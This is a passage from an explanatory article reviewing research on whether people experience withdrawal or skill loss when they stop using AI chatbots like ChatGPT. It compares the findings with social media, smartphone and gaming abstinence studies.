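| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of contact in person | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | +0.14 | No |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No, but the gap grew |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

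The break had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader well-being. The social changes seem to have come partly from asking other people for help. In 7.7 per cent of the written comments, people in the two-week group described asking others for something they would otherwise have asked an AI for, such as a recipe or ideas for work. About 42 per cent of the comments described better social interactions, and about as many described little or no change.

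The effect on loneliness is small and uncertain. Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, points out that the researchers sized the trial to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations. The published p-value of 0.028 implies that the true effect could plausibly lie between 0.01 and 0.19. Participants also knew whether they were on the long break, and some may have made an effort to see friends because of it. The main analysis departed from the preregistered plan, although the planned analysis gave similar estimates.

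Still, the result is the opposite of what withdrawal would produce. Lembke predicted that if the internet went down, the first 10 to 14 days would be painful, as she says they are after quitting any drug. This break lasted 14 days, and the team surveyed people's emotional state four times during it. If the typical user had felt miserable for most of that time, the surveys should have shown it.

Most people also managed to avoid AI. Of the 263 people in the two-week group who finished the trial, 214 (81 per cent) complied fully. In the one-day group, 217 of 237 finishers (92 per cent) did. If every day without AI had the same 8 per cent risk of a lapse, only about 29 per cent of people would have lasted two weeks. This comparison does not suggest that a craving wore people down, though it is inexact because people on the one-day break had much less money to lose and some may have forgotten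 to abstain.

Two weeks after the break, the people who had taken it reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the others did. The ChatGPT records of the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups. Some people may have reported less use because they thought the researchers hoped for it, or the records may have been too variable to reveal a real change. There was no sign of a rebound, whereas rats that have drunk alcohol for months typically drink more than before when they get it back after a period without it.

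The two-week group was also still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. That is slightly puzzling if they had gone back to using ChatGPT about as much as the others. They may have kept some of the social habits they formed during the break. But only 442 of the original 625 people answered this survey, so differences in who replied could also have contributed.

### Who and what the experiment could miss

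At the start, the team excluded people who would not give up a chatbot for $40 a week, who are the people most likely to suffer withdrawal. The hypothetical student who keeps reinstalling her companion app would probably have refused the offer. She might not have qualified anyway, because the trial only accepted people whose main assistant was ChatGPT.

The payment also makes it hard to tell whether people could have stopped without it. Treatments that give people vouchers for staying off cocaine have some success, which doesn't mean those patients were never addicted. A compulsive chatbot user might likewise stop for two weeks to earn an $80 bonus, then start again as soon as the two weeks end.

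A fifth of the participants dropped out. About 26 per cent of the one-day group did not complete the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group. If withdrawal symptoms had made people quit, the two-week group would probably have lost more, but the bonus gave that group a good reason to stay. The imbalance could have distorted the results in either direction. If busy, sociable people were the most likely to leave the one-day group, for example, those who remained would be lonelier on average, and the long break would look more beneficial than it was. Zhao and colleagues used a statistical method to account for missing answers, but it works only if the data they collected can explain who dropped out.

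The main outcomes were loneliness, emotional state and well-being. They did not include craving, which someone can feel strongly without being in a worse mood overall. The team also measured problematic use at the follow-up and found no significant difference between the two groups.

The trial could also have missed a short dip in mood. The first survey during the break came about three days in, and the other three followed over the next eleven days. If people's mood fell by 0.4 standard deviations for the first three or four days and then recovered, only the first survey would record the drop. The average effect across all four would be 0.1 standard deviations, which a trial of this size could easily fail to detect.

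The team could check for a temporary dip in mood, because participants also rated their emotional state in short surveys on the days without a longer one. The main results show socialising day by day but give emotional state only as an average. With about 250 people answering in each group, a comparison on a single day would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations. The comparisons would have to exclude the day when the one-day group was also without AI. A dip on the second to fourth days that disappeared by the second week would look much like mild withdrawal, particularly if it was deepest in the heaviest users. If mood stayed level throughout, it would be hard to argue that ordinary ChatGPT users go through withdrawal at all.

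### Breaks from social media, phones and games

Researchers have run many more abstinence trials with social media than with AI, and on average, people who give up social media do not feel worse. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (2025) pooled ten studies with 4,674 people and, according to its abstract, found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or life satisfaction. Liu, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *Am I Happier Without You?*, pooled 20 randomised trials with about 10,000 people and found a benefit of 0.23 standard deviations. Their analysis covered a wider range of outcomes, including loneliness and depression, and included trials that only limited use or added therapy. *The effects of social media restriction*, another pooled analysis, also found small benefits.

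Results varied widely around these averages. Those that Liu, Mohamad and colleagues pooled ranged from a harm of 0.66 standard deviations to a benefit of 1.58. Many of the trials are also weak. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being* rated 22 of 23 studies as low quality, largely because of how they selected participants and because participants knew which group they were in.

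Some trials have found signs of craving. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes an experiment in which Stieger and Lewetz asked people to give up social media for a week. Cravings and boredom increased, and about 60 per cent of participants went back at least once. Those returns could be relapses, but they could also be responses to social pressure to be online, which participants felt more strongly during the week. Someone may open an app just to find out where friends are meeting. The paper's own study of 51 moderate to heavy users found no increase in the desire to use social media. Both their bad moods and their good moods weakened somewhat during the week.

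Craving and better well-being can occur together. *Effects of a 14-day social media abstinence on mental health and well-being* cites a review that found greater life satisfaction and less stress during breaks from social media, but also more boredom and craving. The Stanford-led experiment could therefore have reduced loneliness while making people crave ChatGPT.

The length of the break may matter too. *Social media reduction or abstinence interventions are providing mental health benefits* (2025) concludes that people need to stay off social media for at least a week to benefit, and that about three weeks may be best. This could be because withdrawal symptoms cancel out the early benefits, or because it takes more than a few days to start seeing friends more often or sleeping better.

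Phone trials are harder to interpret because people use phones for so many things. *Smartphone Restriction and Its Effect on Subjective Withdrawal Related Scores* reports that people without their phones scored higher on a withdrawal scale and were more afraid of missing out, but their moods did not change. According to *Problematic Smartphone Use Leads to Behavioral and Cognitive Self-Control Deficits*, the trial had 127 participants, and the restricted group answered questions three times a day for 72 hours. The scores showed no significant trend over time. Withdrawal should rise and then fall, although three days may be too short to see both.

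Walsh, Regan and colleagues (2024), in *Does Putting Down Your Smartphone Make You Happier?*, asked one group to restrict its smartphone use, another its social media use and a third its water use, and placed no restriction on a fourth. The water group helps separate the effect of losing a particular technology from the nuisance of following a rule. People who restricted their phones were less lonely and stressed and more satisfied with life, while those who restricted only social media had few benefits and more negative emotions. A trial of AI could use the same design.

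All these trials studied mostly ordinary users, but researchers can only find out whether withdrawal occurs in a behavioural addiction by studying people who have one. *Ecological momentary assessment in internet gaming disorder* (Killer, Klar and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 males aged 15 to 25 who met the DSM-5 criteria for gaming disorder. Each spent one week gaming freely and another hardly gaming, in random order, and reported his feelings on a study phone at least twice a day.

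| Weekly average | Gaming freely | Gaming restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of gaming | 18.8 | 0.4 |
| Craving | 43.0 | 40.6 |
| Stress | 24.0 | 20.9 |
| Negative emotions | 21.0 | 18.1 |

Killer and colleagues had expected the last three to rise without games, but none changed significantly. Craving was high in both weeks, whereas it had averaged only 13.5 in a comparison group without the disorder. As in the Stanford-led trial, averaging could hide a brief rise, since a 20-point increase lasting one day would raise the weekly average by only about 3 points. The gamers also answered somewhat fewer prompts during the restricted week, and may have ignored the phone when they felt worst.

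An uneventful break from ChatGPT is weak evidence against behavioural addiction if people with a recognised gaming problem can also stop for a week without measurable withdrawal. It is stronger evidence against the claim that stopping AI feels like stopping a drug, because a smoker's first week without cigarettes is usually much harder.

### Craving AI or missing a useful tool?

A small study from South Korea found that a break from chatbots can be unpleasant without any clear sign of craving. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users to work without chatbots for four days and write in a diary whenever they felt the urge to use one. The group included students, a developer, a DJ and an English teacher. The researchers chose people who scored high on dependence on AI for tasks, and deliberately did not ask about emotional dependence.

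The participants were frustrated, and some were anxious about how slowly they worked. They put tasks off until the study ended or settled for a lower standard. One stopped polishing English emails to a professor. Participants compared the experience to living without a dishwasher, a car or Google, which people miss because they are useful. One participant said they would not have joined if they had had a coding assignment due that week.

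Some participants disliked asking other people for help because they feared being a nuisance, although two found human help better than a chatbot's. This fits the Stanford-led finding that people without AI turn to each other, and suggests why they had stopped doing so. Participants also felt more ownership of work they had done alone.

The diaries can't show how often people wanted AI, because Oh and colleagues asked for at least five entries a day and received 200, exactly the minimum for ten people over four days. The study also had no comparison group. But the entries show that losing access to AI can be very disruptive without being withdrawal in the medical sense.

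Oh and colleagues interpret the difficulties as a sign that people have reorganised their work around AI, not that they have lost skills. This explains the postponed tasks and slow searches well, but it seems less convincing for the participant who described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". He blamed his habit of copying code back and forth without fully understanding it.

### Performance after AI is removed

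Controlled experiments provide better evidence about ability. In 2025 Hamsa Bastani and colleagues published a trial in which nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practised maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version designed to tutor them, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48 per cent, but when its users took an exam without it, they scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without AI. The tutoring version, which gave hints instead of answers, raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

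In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues found a similar effect after only about ten minutes. They gave some American adults a GPT-5 assistant for a series of problems and removed it without warning for the last three, while others worked alone throughout. Participants lost no money for wrong answers or skipped problems, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

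| Task | People analysed | Last three problems solved (had AI / worked alone) | Last three problems skipped (had AI / worked alone) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a better design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. To stay in the analysis, people had to solve at least 3 of the first 12 problems, and weak students with AI could do this by copying its answers. The exclusions removed 43 people who worked alone but only 6 who had AI, so the group without AI ended up stronger. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested everybody beforehand and excluded people based on their scores. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer significant.

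How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints and 89 per cent for those who ignored the AI. Participants chose their own approach, so the differences may partly reflect ability or diligence. The three groups had done about equally well on the first test, but that test had only three easy questions.

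People who let the AI do the work missed about a dozen problems' worth of practice, which is enough to explain their lower scores. They probably didn't forget how to add fractions in ten minutes. Skipping problems is more interesting because it suggests a change in motivation. Liu and colleagues propose that after watching AI solve a problem in seconds, people find doing the same work themselves more tiresome. The researchers tested people immediately, so the feeling may have worn off by the next day.

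Experienced professionals may also lose some of their ability. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, these doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so a change in patients or workload could have contributed to the fall. The MIT EEG study raised a similar concern about essay writing, but on weaker evidence.

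### Lost skill is a different problem from addiction

A missed growth can become a cancer, so lost skill may do more harm than many compulsions. But no one would call the Polish doctors addicted, since they presumably felt no urge to use the software outside work and may not have noticed their loss of skill. Even the Korean participants, who knew they relied on AI, often underestimated how long a task would take without it.

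Withdrawal fades with time, but a lost skill returns only with practice. To tell which problem heavy users have, researchers could take AI away from them for three weeks and give half of them a human assistant who did the same tasks just as quickly. If the assistant removed their distress, they had been missing the help. If people with an assistant still longed for the chatbot, craving or attachment would better explain their distress.

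Lost skill can nevertheless make AI harder to give up. Suppose a report takes someone two hours to write alone and half an hour with AI, so AI saves 90 minutes. If the person's own writing slows until the same report takes three hours, AI saves 150 minutes. The person now has a stronger reason to use AI, even though it has become no better or more enjoyable. Liu and colleagues describe a similar loop, in which each use of AI makes working alone feel harder and so encourages the next. This could look like growing craving to an observer.

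Reliance on AI becomes compulsive use if the person wants to cut down and repeatedly fails, as some of the computing students in *Stuck in a Spiral* felt they had. Compulsive use can also come first. The invented student who stays up role-playing until 3 a.m. might start asking a chatbot to write her essays because she is too tired to write them herself. If she then deleted her apps, she would have cravings and would no longer know how to write an essay.
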